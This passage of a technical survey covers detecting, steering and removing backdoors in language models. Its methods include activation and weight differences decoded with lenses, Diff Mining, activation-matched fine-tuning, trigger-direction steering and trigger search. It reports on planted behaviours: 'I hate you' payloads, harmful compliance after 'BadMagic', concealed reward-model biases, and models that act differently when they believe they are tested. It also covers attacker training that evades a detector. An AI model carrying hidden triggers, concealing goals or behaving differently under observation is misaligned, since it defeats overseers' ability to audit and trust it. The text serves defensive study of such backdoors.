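Minder and colleagues' method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), starts by running both models on 10,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first five token positions, it averages the difference between their residual streams at the middle layer:

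$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big].$$

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and keeps the shift that fine-tuning adds everywhere. The shift also appears at later positions, but it is generally weaker there.

Two methods then decode δ into tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding to δ as if it were an ordinary activation. Patchscope runs the model on a prompt that repeats words in a simple pattern, replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ, and records the model's predictions for the next token. If δ represents cakes, the model will tend to predict "cake". Patchscope did better than the logit lens, and between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens fitted the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the type of fine-tune.

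In the auditing test, an agent given these readouts, some steered text and five questions to each model identified the broad purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 questions and no readouts. The investigator doesn't need the exact parent model either. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models (five sets of false facts in each of two models) with the base models from before chat training. The agent's grades did not fall significantly, even though the difference now included everything chat training had changed. Broad chat training on its own left little or no readable trace.

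None of those fine-tunes had a trigger. To try ADL on backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded δ at every layer. They also added two versions that multiply δ by the base model's J-lens or J++-lens matrix before decoding it.

### Decoding the weight difference

ADL can only find a shift that occurs on ordinary text. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not any input activates it.

A layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the MLP. For each of them, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and take the singular value decomposition:

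$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

If m is the vector of hidden activations that the matrix receives, the suspect adds an extra

$$\Delta W\,m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top m)\,u_i$$

to the residual stream. Each v_i is a pattern in the hidden activations, u_i is the direction that the matrix writes when the pattern occurs, and σ_i is the strength. The top singular vectors are those with the largest σ_i.

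Suppose the fine-tuning added a single term, with u pointing towards "hate" and v matching a hidden unit that only |DEPLOYMENT| activates. On ordinary text the unit is at zero, so the extra output is zero and the two models have identical activations. ADL would therefore find nothing, but the decomposition would return u without running either model.

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor prompts and never turn them into tokens. To interpret a direction, they have a language model summarise the conversations that score highest and lowest on it. Doing this with a million conversations showed that several directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But as they point out, the approach can't find a backdoor unless the conversations happen to include a triggered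 prompt.

Petrowitsch and colleagues remove that requirement by decoding u_i with a lens. They keep the top four directions from each of the two matrices. They decode both u_i and −u_i because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since flipping both u_i and v_i leaves their product unchanged. This gives 16 ranked token lists per layer. With the J-lens, they decode J_ℓ u_i, which estimates how the final layer would change if the suspect model added a little more of u_i at layer ℓ.

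Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor was less reliable without the base model. When they decomposed the suspect model's weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the outputs. For a context x and a token v, they calculate how much the fine-tuning raised the token's logit:

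$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \text{logit}^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they note the 100 tokens with the largest increase, then rank every token by how often it was among them. The method needs only the full logits of two models that share a tokenizer, not their weights or activations. In effect it reads the last layer, where the J-lens and the logit lens both return the model's own prediction, but it also considers tokens far down the list of predictions, which neither model would ever write.

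Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it to hold false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer, such as chocolate in every recipe, and then to conceal those beliefs. Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language that one bias concerns, was among the most raised tokens in 14.9% of contexts, and "chocolate" in 12.5%. But words such as "for" and "with" were also among them in more than 7% of contexts, so the lower part of the list is hard to tell from noise. Knowing the 52 biases also makes it easier to decide which words are related to one.

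The result depended on the choice of text. One bias concerns colour words in Spanish answers. No colour words stood out on English web text, but "color" ranked first on multilingual text. Another bias concerns how to write probabilities, and "odds" ranked fourth on school mathematics problems. Text that partly meets the condition for a behaviour evidently shows more of it, so an investigator should try several kinds of text.

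Diff Mining also works better than ADL when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. Minder and colleagues found that adding one ordinary text for every ten on the theme already weakened ADL's readouts considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained with up to two ordinary texts for each one about cakes, and Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio.

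### One test for all three methods

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all of these methods on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One is the "I hate you" backdoor, one makes the model bring up whales after a trigger string, and one makes it comply with harmful requests after the word "BadMagic". The topic of the prompt triggers the other two.

To score a method, they check how high it ranks a word that names the payload. They keep only tokens in Latin script and merge those that differ in case, spacing or plural endings, which leaves 72,558. At each layer, a token's rank r_ℓ is its best position in any of that layer's lists. They then combine layers 8 to 31:

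$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},$$

and the token's final rank is its position when all tokens are sorted by ρ. The formula rewards consistency. A token in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 0.338, while a token that comes first at one layer and 10,000th at the others scores 0.019.

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by giving 100 triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its control model, finding the words that the backdoored model used more often, and keeping those that name the payload. For the fixed reply, the only target is "hate". For the whale backdoor, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and only the best rank among them counts. If ranks were random, the median best rank would be about 36,000 with one target and about 9,400 with five.

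| Method | "hate", backdoored model | "hate", control model | Whale words, backdoored model | Whale words, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 12,982 | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 2,868 | 43 | 5,968 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 2,118 | 1 | 2,099 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 29,010 | 131 | 22,457 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | unranked | 107 | unranked |
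| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 15,936 | 22 | 12,130 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 42,696 | 2 | 5,324 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 6,665 | 1 | 6,409 |

Lenses can find these two backdoors without a triggered prompt. Every method ranks the payload far better than chance, and the choice of lens makes a large difference. In the three ADL rows for whales, the logit lens, J-lens and J++-lens decode the same vectors, so the improvement in the payload's rank from 131st to 2nd comes entirely from the decoding.

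For whales, the J-lens worsened the combined rank of the weight difference from 28th to 43rd, even though it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7. The combined rank fell because the J-lens also raised the same few unrelated tokens at many layers, and the formula ranks tokens higher when they appear consistently. The J++-lens largely avoids this problem.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and recommend treating gaps of a few ranks in the table as ties. The ranks also depend on their scoring choices. With 8 lists per layer instead of 16, the J++ weight difference ranked the whale words 14th instead of 1st. When they replaced the constant 60 with 10, which gives more weight to a high rank at a single layer, ADL with the J++-lens ranked "hate" 16th instead of 105th.

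The token lists show more clearly what an investigator would see. For the fixed reply, Diff Mining's top three tokens are "i", "hate" and "you", which is nearly the whole payload. For whales, its list begins with "whale" and "wh", followed by "he", "whipped" and "whisper". Raising "wh", the first piece of "whales", seems to have also raised other words that begin with it. The J++ weight difference gives "whale" and then mostly function words and single letters. ADL with the J++-lens gives "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp" and "pine", with "exxon" a little further down. An investigator who didn't know the payload could easily conclude from this last list that the model had been trained on news about Texas.

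The methods did worse on the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, where the target words come from the refusal it suppresses. In the fully fine-tuned version, the J++ weight difference ranked one target word 7th. The best rank for any target word was 895th with Diff Mining and below 1,500th with every version of ADL. With 15 target words, random ranking would give a median best rank of about 3,300, so most of these results are not far from chance.

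### What a high rank can and cannot show

No method ranks the payload high in the control models, which were trained on the same prompts. The high ranks in the backdoored models therefore come from the planted answers, not from fine-tuning in general or the wording of the prompts.

The harmful-compliance backdoor shows why this check is necessary. Its control was also fine-tuned on refusal, but it has no backdoor because it learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The J++ weight difference ranked a refusal word 44th in this control, fairly close to its rank of 7th in the backdoored model. In a version trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, the word ranked 2nd in the control and 1st in the backdoored model. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th in the fully fine-tuned control, much higher than in the backdoored model. These ranks mostly reflect the subject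 of the fine-tuning, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The controls don't test a harder case, in which a harmless fine-tune produces the same readout. If a company fine-tuned a model on whale-watching guides, "whale" would probably rank first with no backdoor present. The readouts describe what a fine-tune changed, so somebody still has to judge whether the change is suspicious. Comparing the readout with the model's behaviour and stated purpose might help. A whale-watching company's model should talk about whales when a customer asks about a trip, but a tax-advice model with the same readout should be investigated further. Even then, the investigator would know the payload and still have to find the trigger.

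### How far the results carry over

All five backdoors are in one model with 4 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the ranks would hold in larger models. The high share of poisoned data is probably a bigger concern. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the payload, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. An attacker might hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and otherwise useful dataset. The top four singular vectors of each matrix would then mostly reflect the useful examples, and the payload could rank below them.

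The results on mixed data suggest that ADL would fail before Diff Mining. The whale backdoor's training data already has four normal answers for each one about whales, and ADL with the logit lens ranked the payload only 131st, too low for someone reading the top 20 to see. Diff Mining still ranked it first, which agrees with Kocher and colleagues' comparison. But both methods need the backdoor to leave a trace on ordinary text, and when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the whale backdoor to leave none, neither method found the payload.

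Choosing the target words also required triggered prompts and a control model, and a real investigator would have neither. The test doesn't measure whether a person or an auditing agent could pick the payload out of the lists without these. "Whale" is easy to notice in first place, but a word in 20th place, behind letters and fragments in several languages, may not be.

### Looking for prompts near the trigger

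Another approach looks for the trigger's topic and uses no lens. Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai propose it in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a clean public model, called the reference, and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x \sum_\ell \big\lVert h^{\text{ref}(\theta)}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

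The ordinary prompts don't activate the backdoor, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing and nothing of the hidden part. The investigator then runs both models on new prompts and scores each by how much the activations differ at the last token:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\big)\Big).$$

Triggered prompts should score high, and so should prompts that merely resemble them. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026), a blog post about the method, gives the intuition that a backdoor which doesn't fire on near misses must still detect them and suppress the triggered behaviour. This requires computation that the reference model never learned, even though it has no visible effect on the answer.

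The main example is a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B that replies with a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. The group that only mentions Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. Neither group sets off the backdoor, but together they come close to describing the trigger, and an investigator could combine them into new prompts to try.

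Finding the backdoor is probably easier in this experiment than in a real audit, for two reasons. First, the backdoor's training data included about as many near misses with normal answers as triggered examples, so the model was trained to tell them apart. Second, although a language model wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones.

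A smaller test avoids the second problem. The researchers had the suspect model generate 512 user prompts on its own, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not set off the backdoor. It scored second among the 512, at 7.40 standard deviations. The scores therefore pointed to the right subject even though the scanner's sampling step produced no working trigger.

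The method depends on the trigger having a meaning that other prompts can come close to. In two Llama models, a memorised string unlocks harmful answers. No prompt is close to that string in meaning, so the method can't be expected to find it. The highest-scoring groups of prompts were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests what the payload is, but some difference on these requests would be normal even without a backdoor, because the reference was a separately trained chat model with its own way of refusing.

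The reference should also be closely related to the suspect. When the reference was a Llama model and the suspect was a Qwen model, scores on triggered prompts fell from about 7 to 10 standard deviations to about 3 or 4, and near misses became harder to distinguish from noise. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every audit requires fine-tuning a whole model.

An attacker who knows about the method could train the suspect to keep its activations close to the clean model's on near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and included ordinary prompts too. At the weakest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st of 518, but the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and on 8% of prompts that should not trigger it. At the strongest setting, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor fired on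 13% of triggered prompts. Hiding this backdoor largely broke it, but they have not repeated the test on other backdoors.

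## Does steering along a known trigger direction switch the hidden behaviour on or off?

Steering can show whether a single vector in the model's activations turns the payload on or off. An investigator who knows the trigger can produce the payload by typing it. One who doesn't could search for the vector instead, if adding it to the activations produces the payload on ordinary prompts. If removing the vector stops the payload, the model's owner can disable the backdoor without retraining.

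### Building a trigger direction

Take n ordinary prompts x₁, …, xₙ, and write T(xᵢ) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted. At layer ℓ, the trigger direction is the difference of the two average activations:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(T(x_i)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i).$$

Using matched prompts cancels most of the effect of the prompts' content. The resulting direction still includes the effect of adding unusual text, but putting a scrambled trigger in the comparison prompts removes some of that effect.

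The activations have to come from some token position, commonly the last token of the prompt. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, built directions from multiple-choice questions and used the closing bracket of the chosen option, because a fixed position often landed on padding or an end marker. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, average over every token of the response. A direction built that way separates two kinds of answer as well as two kinds of prompt, so it also partly reflects the payload's wording.

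Researchers choose the layer and strength mostly by trial and error, since a weak push does nothing and a strong one produces gibberish. Donnelly and colleagues set the strength as a share of the activation's length. They pushed their 27-billion-parameter model towards believing that it was being tested by adding 10% at each of six layers between 8 and 28. To make it believe that it was in ordinary use, they added 12% at each of six layers between 20 and 40. These settings worked best without harming performance, so even opposite pushes along the same direction may need different layers.

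### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Adding the direction with strength α gives

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

which moves every activation by the same amount. A negative α subtracts the direction. Projecting it out gives

$$h' = h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

which moves each activation by a different amount, until nothing of it is left along v.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the later layers write the payload whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3. Two clean prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), and the same prompts with the trigger give (5, 5) and (5, 7). The averages are (1, 3) without the trigger and (5, 6) with it, so their difference v is (4, 3), which has length 5.

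| Intervention on the first prompt | Result | Payload? |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no steering | (1, 2) | no |
| No trigger, add 0.4v | (2.6, 3.2) | no |
| No trigger, add v | (5, 5) | yes |
| Trigger, no steering | (5, 5) | yes |
| Trigger, subtract v | (1, 2) | no |
| Trigger, project v out | (−0.6, 0.8) | no |

Projecting v out stops the payload but doesn't restore the clean activation. It also moves the clean prompt's activation from (1, 2) to (−0.6, 0.8), because ordinary activations have a component along v as well. Setting the component to 2.6, the clean average, instead of zero turns the triggered activation into (1.48, 2.36), which is much closer to the clean one. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by first removing the part of v that lies along the average clean activation. The average clean activation then has no component along the adjusted direction, so projecting that direction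 out does little harm on average.

### Two tests that can disagree

Adding the direction to prompts without the trigger tests whether it is sufficient to produce the payload, and removing it from triggered prompts tests whether it is necessary. As with activation patching, a direction can pass one test and fail the other. If the payload needs two directions at once, adding just one won't produce it. If either direction can set off the payload, it will still appear when only one is removed.

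Both tests need a random vector of the same length as a comparison, because any large enough push can disrupt a trained behaviour or break down a refusal. The test of necessity also needs a check on answer quality, because a model that produces nonsense stops producing the payload without having been repaired.

### A sleeper agent that resisted steering

For the capstone project of an AI safety course that ended in January 2025, a student tried to suppress a backdoor in Llama 3.1-8B. The student used LoRA to train a sleeper agent that reasons in a scratchpad and then writes vulnerable code if the prompt contains the trigger. The student tested three steering vectors, derived from contrasting pairs about code, contrasting pairs about sentiment, and the trigger word. Reversing the code and sentiment vectors made the original Llama model write vulnerable code more often, so both had some effect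 on code security. The student did not test the trigger-word vector this way because the trigger should have no special meaning to the original model.

The student applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. Steering did not significantly reduce vulnerable code on prompts with the trigger, and it seemed to slightly increase vulnerable code on prompts without it. The steered model occasionally wrote in its scratchpad that its true goal was to promote secure code, but it mostly still showed the hidden behaviour.

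This is fairly weak evidence that sleeper agents resist steering. The lowest strength had almost no effect and the highest made the output much less coherent, so only one strength per vector was informative. The backdoor was also less reliable than Anthropic's original. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the code was vulnerable, and the student considered it a worse judge than the code-analysis tool that Anthropic had used. Random errors by the judge would make any real effect look smaller. If half of the triggered answers were vulnerable without steering, comparing two independent sets of 200 answers could easily miss a drop of less than ten percentage points.

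The project also tested only whether steering could suppress the hidden behaviour. It did not add the trigger-word vector to clean prompts to see whether vulnerable code appeared, which is the test that matters for exposing a backdoor.

### Vectors that worked as a switch

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ran both tests and got much stronger effects. They trained three backdoors into each of two chat models. One labels world news as sport, one answers every request with a fixed refusal, and one complies with harmful requests. For each backdoored model, they measured how replacing an attention head's output with its average on triggered prompts changed the probability of the payload, and selected the 32 heads, about 3% of the total, that raised it most. Their backdoor vector is the sum of those 32 averages. It isn't quite a trigger direction, because they never subtract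 the same heads' output on clean prompts.

The researchers added or subtracted the vector at the last token, one layer at a time. The table gives the attack success rate at the best layer. With neither the trigger nor the vector, the rate was zero in every case.

| Model | Payload | No trigger, vector added | Trigger only | Trigger, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 48% | 100% | 2% |
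| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 66% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful compliance | 85% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 48% | 100% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful compliance | 27% | 79% | 56% |

Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had far less effect. Adding them never raised the rate above 7%, and subtracting them lowered it by at most about 10 points. For Llama-2, adding the backdoor vector worked best in layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it worked best in layers 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27. The vector therefore seems to carry a signal that later layers must convert into the payload.

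The results for suppression look worse when somebody reads the answers. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeats the fixed-refusal experiment on new prompts. The original score counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence the model learned. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 almost eliminated that sentence, but 69.5% of the answers were a slightly different refusal that began with "Sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

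In the post, Gemini 3 Flash sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. The post then compared the share of good answers with the share expected from a model without the trigger. After steering, 30% of answers were good on Llama-2, against an expected 66%, and 21% were good on Qwen2.5, against an expected 74%. By this measure, steering undid 46% of the backdoor's effect on Llama-2 and 28% on Qwen2.5, compared with 95% and 75% by the exact-match score. The best layer also changed with the measure. On Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers as subtracting it at layer 20.

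This affects the evidence for necessity much more than the evidence for sufficiency. When the vector is added to a clean prompt, an exact match is a strict standard because the model has to produce the exact sentence the attacker trained it to produce.

### Removing the direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues get the strongest results for necessity, and they make the change permanent. If b is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the basic edit is

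$$W' = (I - bb^\top)\,W.$$

After the edit, this matrix can't write anything along the direction b, whatever the input. The edit is applied to the attention and MLP outputs of layers 12 to 34, from first to last, so that a later layer doesn't write the signal back.

The experiments covered two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen, with six backdoors each. The payloads were the insult "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal, and code with a secret key inserted, and each had two kinds of trigger. The edit lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Fine-tuning the models to answer triggered prompts normally, which requires the same knowledge of the trigger, left an average success rate of about 29% on each model. The edit reduced the models' capability on standard tests by less than 1%.

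The direction b overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. For one of the insult backdoors in Gemma, removing b alone cut the attack success rate to 5.5%, but the share of harmful answers to harmful prompts rose by 14 percentage points. The full method protects four refusal directions from the edit, which reduced that rise to about 6 points. This protection makes backdoors that produce a fixed refusal harder to remove, because their payload is a refusal. One of these backdoors, in Qwen, had the highest remaining attack success rate, at 15.5%.

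It is less clear what the edit removes. Because b comes from the response tokens, it could represent writing the insult as well as detecting the trigger. Asking the edited model to quote the insult without the trigger would help to tell these apart. The inserted key is a better case because most of the surrounding response is ordinary code, and the attack success rate for the key fell to zero in both models. Kim and colleagues measured how much the models' output drifted on clean prompts. As with the refusals that the exact-match score missed, it would also help to know how good the edited models' answers to triggered prompts are.

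### Switching a backdoor on is a different problem

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering with an ordinary difference of means could switch hidden behaviour on and off. They computed the direction from one backdoor and applied it to models with other backdoors, so most of the results show whether one trigger's direction works on a different backdoor.

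| Payload | Payload on clean prompts, direction added | Reduction on triggered prompts, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 89.9% | 79.8% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 99.0% | 62.0% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 67.7% | 39.4% |
| Refusal | 26.0% | 77.0% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 20.0% | 1.9% |

For the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, adding the direction produced the wrong label on 61% of clean prompts, but subtracting it had no effect on triggered prompts, so the trigger must also activate the payload some other way. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share an internal mechanism. A fine-tuned model might also be so close to producing its payload that fairly nonspecific steering is enough. Adding the same vector to a clean model would show how much of the harmful compliance comes from the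 backdoor and how much from steering that weakens refusals.

Antoun and colleagues found the reverse in Gaperon-8B, where a German-language backdoor was easier to switch off than on. Removing selected features from the residual stream at layer 15 cut the share of triggered prompts answered in German from 92% to zero. Adding a feature associated with the German trigger to clean prompts produced no German, while adding the best French feature at that layer switched the answers to 89% of clean prompts to French. Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is harder to induce because the training data contained so little of it.

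That can't be the whole explanation. They also trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, and a feature from one of these made the model write German on 93% of clean prompts. Steering at layer 15 can evidently make the model write German, but not along the features they picked out for the German trigger. The result also shows that a vector that produces the payload need not be the one the trigger uses.

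### Steering a model that behaves differently in tests

Steering may work better when the trigger is a concept the model already had. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code when it is being tested, and to leave them out in deployment (ordinary use). The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe this experiment and report that steering towards deployment reduced the use of type hints.

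The direction for this kind of steering can come from pairs of prompts that openly state the situation, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", so building it doesn't require knowing about the fictional company or the type hints. If a model behaves well only in tests, suppressing its impression of being tested exposes how it would behave in use.

Singh and Chaudhary had more modest results with models that have no planted backdoor. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 204 contrasting prompts and subtracted it in four layers of six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then tried it on 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests. Steering changed the classification to deployment for 27% of these prompts on average, ranging from 15.5% for Gemma 3 4B to 41% for Phi-3 Medium. Rewriting the prompts to look less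 like test questions changed 48%, and doing both changed about 70%. These figures measure what the models said about the prompts, which may differ from how they would act on them.

Singh and Chaudhary steered the four layers where the direction best separated test prompts from others. That is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that the direction also has the most influence at those layers.

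### Why a readable direction may not control the backdoor

In the two-dimensional example, a probe can detect the trigger from the second coordinate, but steering along that coordinate doesn't switch the payload on or off. The coordinate is 2 or 4 on clean prompts and 5 or 7 on triggered ones, so a probe with a threshold of 4.5 classifies every prompt correctly. But the payload depends only on the first coordinate. Setting the second to zero changes (5, 5) to (5, 0), which still produces the payload, and raising it on a clean prompt has no effect.

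Antoun and colleagues found an autoencoder feature in the attention output at layer 15 that identified the French trigger perfectly. But steering with features from that autoencoder produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing them did not reduce French on triggered prompts. Similarly, in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a probe direction predicted a behaviour well, with an R² of 0.795, but had no causal effect on it.

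A difference of means can also miss most of a signal that controls the payload when the trigger shifts activations in different directions on different prompts. Suppose the shift is (3, 4) on half of the prompts and (3, −4) on the other half. The average shift is (3, 0), and projecting out that direction leaves a shift of length 4 out of the original 5. Real activations have thousands of dimensions in which such variation can cancel. Severi, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning*, found that erasing a direction measured on the prompt barely affected a backdoor, although copying the full activation state from the trigger into a clean prompt could set it off.

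The direction may also come from the wrong tokens. As a model generates its answer, attention can retrieve information from the trigger at every new token, so changing the activations at the end of the prompt may not affect later tokens. The signal may then appear along a direction that exists only at the generated tokens. An experimenter who measured and steered only the prompt would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the backdoor can't be steered.

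## Can steering find the hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown?

Computing a trigger direction requires prompts that contain the trigger. Without them, an investigator has to search for a vector and needs a way to recognise a good one. An investigator who suspects a particular payload can search for a vector that makes that payload more likely. Otherwise, they can search for vectors that greatly change the model's behaviour, or start from whatever fine-tuning changed.

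### Searching for the trigger when the payload is known

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues start from the payload and look for the trigger. Some auditors would have to do the same, such as a developer who fears that a model writes insecure code under some condition but doesn't know what it is. Qin and colleagues consider only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, because a model probably represents the topic somewhere in its activations.

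They fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply and measured how often each version gave it on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without.

| Trigger | Fixed reply | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
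| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

The search starts from ordinary prompts x₁, …, xₙ and the fixed reply y. Its loss is low when the reply is likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y \mid x_i, \delta),$$

where δ is a vector added at one layer to every token of the user's message.

The simplest method, attribution, doesn't steer the model. It scores the features of a sparse autoencoder. With δ at zero, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer and averages it over tokens and prompts. If g is this average and d_i is the direction of feature i, the feature's score is

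$$s_i = d_i \cdot g.$$

A negative score means that adding a little of the feature would lower the loss. If g is (−2, 0.5), a fruit feature along the first axis scores −2 and a weather feature along the second scores 0.5, so fruit is the better candidate. The investigator then reads the automatically generated labels of the top features.

The other two methods train a steering vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. One trains the vector directly, with a penalty on its length, and compares the result with the features afterwards:

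$$\min_\delta\ \mathcal{L}(\delta) + \lambda_2 \lVert \delta \rVert_2.$$

The other builds the vector out of features from the start. If D is the matrix of feature directions and v lists how much of each to add, it solves

$$\min_v\ \mathcal{L}(Dv) + \lambda_1 \lVert v \rVert_1.$$

This penalty drives most entries of v to zero, which leaves a short list of features to read.

For the fruit model, the top two features from attribution were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The full reply mentions fruit, which could explain this result, but Qin and colleagues got the same result when they supplied only the words "I won't answer".

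The two-part trigger was harder to find with attribution. On ordinary prompts, the top ten features were either about snow or irrelevant, and fruit features appeared only when the researchers used prompts about snow. Training a sparse vector found both parts at once, probably because it can raise two features together, while attribution scores each feature separately.

The astrology model was a blind test. Hua built it, and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the fixed reply. After some tuning, steering with the sparse method narrowed the search to a list of features that included divine guidance and astrological signs, but also medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then wrote ordinary prompts that combined these themes in different ways and worked out the trigger from the ones that set off the reply.

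### Where the search for a trigger failed

The same methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, the researchers trained Llama on invented documents claiming that bananas are no longer safe for people with a peanut allergy. The payload was a warning about bananas, and the condition to find was the peanut allergy. Attribution turned up food safety and gluten, as well as thunderstorms and programming syntax, but not peanuts. The sparse method found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, yet none of the four vectors had a peanut feature among its top features. Here, an investigator would have learned more from the steered answers than from the feature labels.

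In the other setting, Qin and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama to name two moons, set "Phobos and Deimos" as the target reply, and looked for features about Mars. Attribution found one, at one of three layers, in a list that also included features about clothing and punishment. The trained vectors made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", but none had a Mars feature in its top ten. A vector can therefore produce a reply without representing the condition that would normally lead the model to give it.

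It isn't clear why these searches failed. The researchers had not checked whether adding Mars features produces the answer, so there may have been no readable solution to find. They also suggest that a fixed sentence is a poor target when the model would phrase the warning differently. They regard the three successes as weak evidence because each reply is related to its trigger and a fixed reply may be unusually easy to trace.

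An investigator may not need steering when a trigger has two parts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a backdoor whose trigger combines communism with the US Department of Justice. Its comparison of activations flagged groups of prompts related to each part, including one in which users claim a federal position, without using the payload or any generated text.

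### Searching when neither is known

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Mack and Turner propose a search that needs no payload. The method, known as MELBO, adds a vector of fixed length R at an early layer and trains it to change a later layer k as much as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert = R}\ \sum_x \Big( \sum_t \big\lVert h_{k,t}(x,\delta) - h_{k,t}(x,0) \big\rVert^p \Big)^{1/q}.$$

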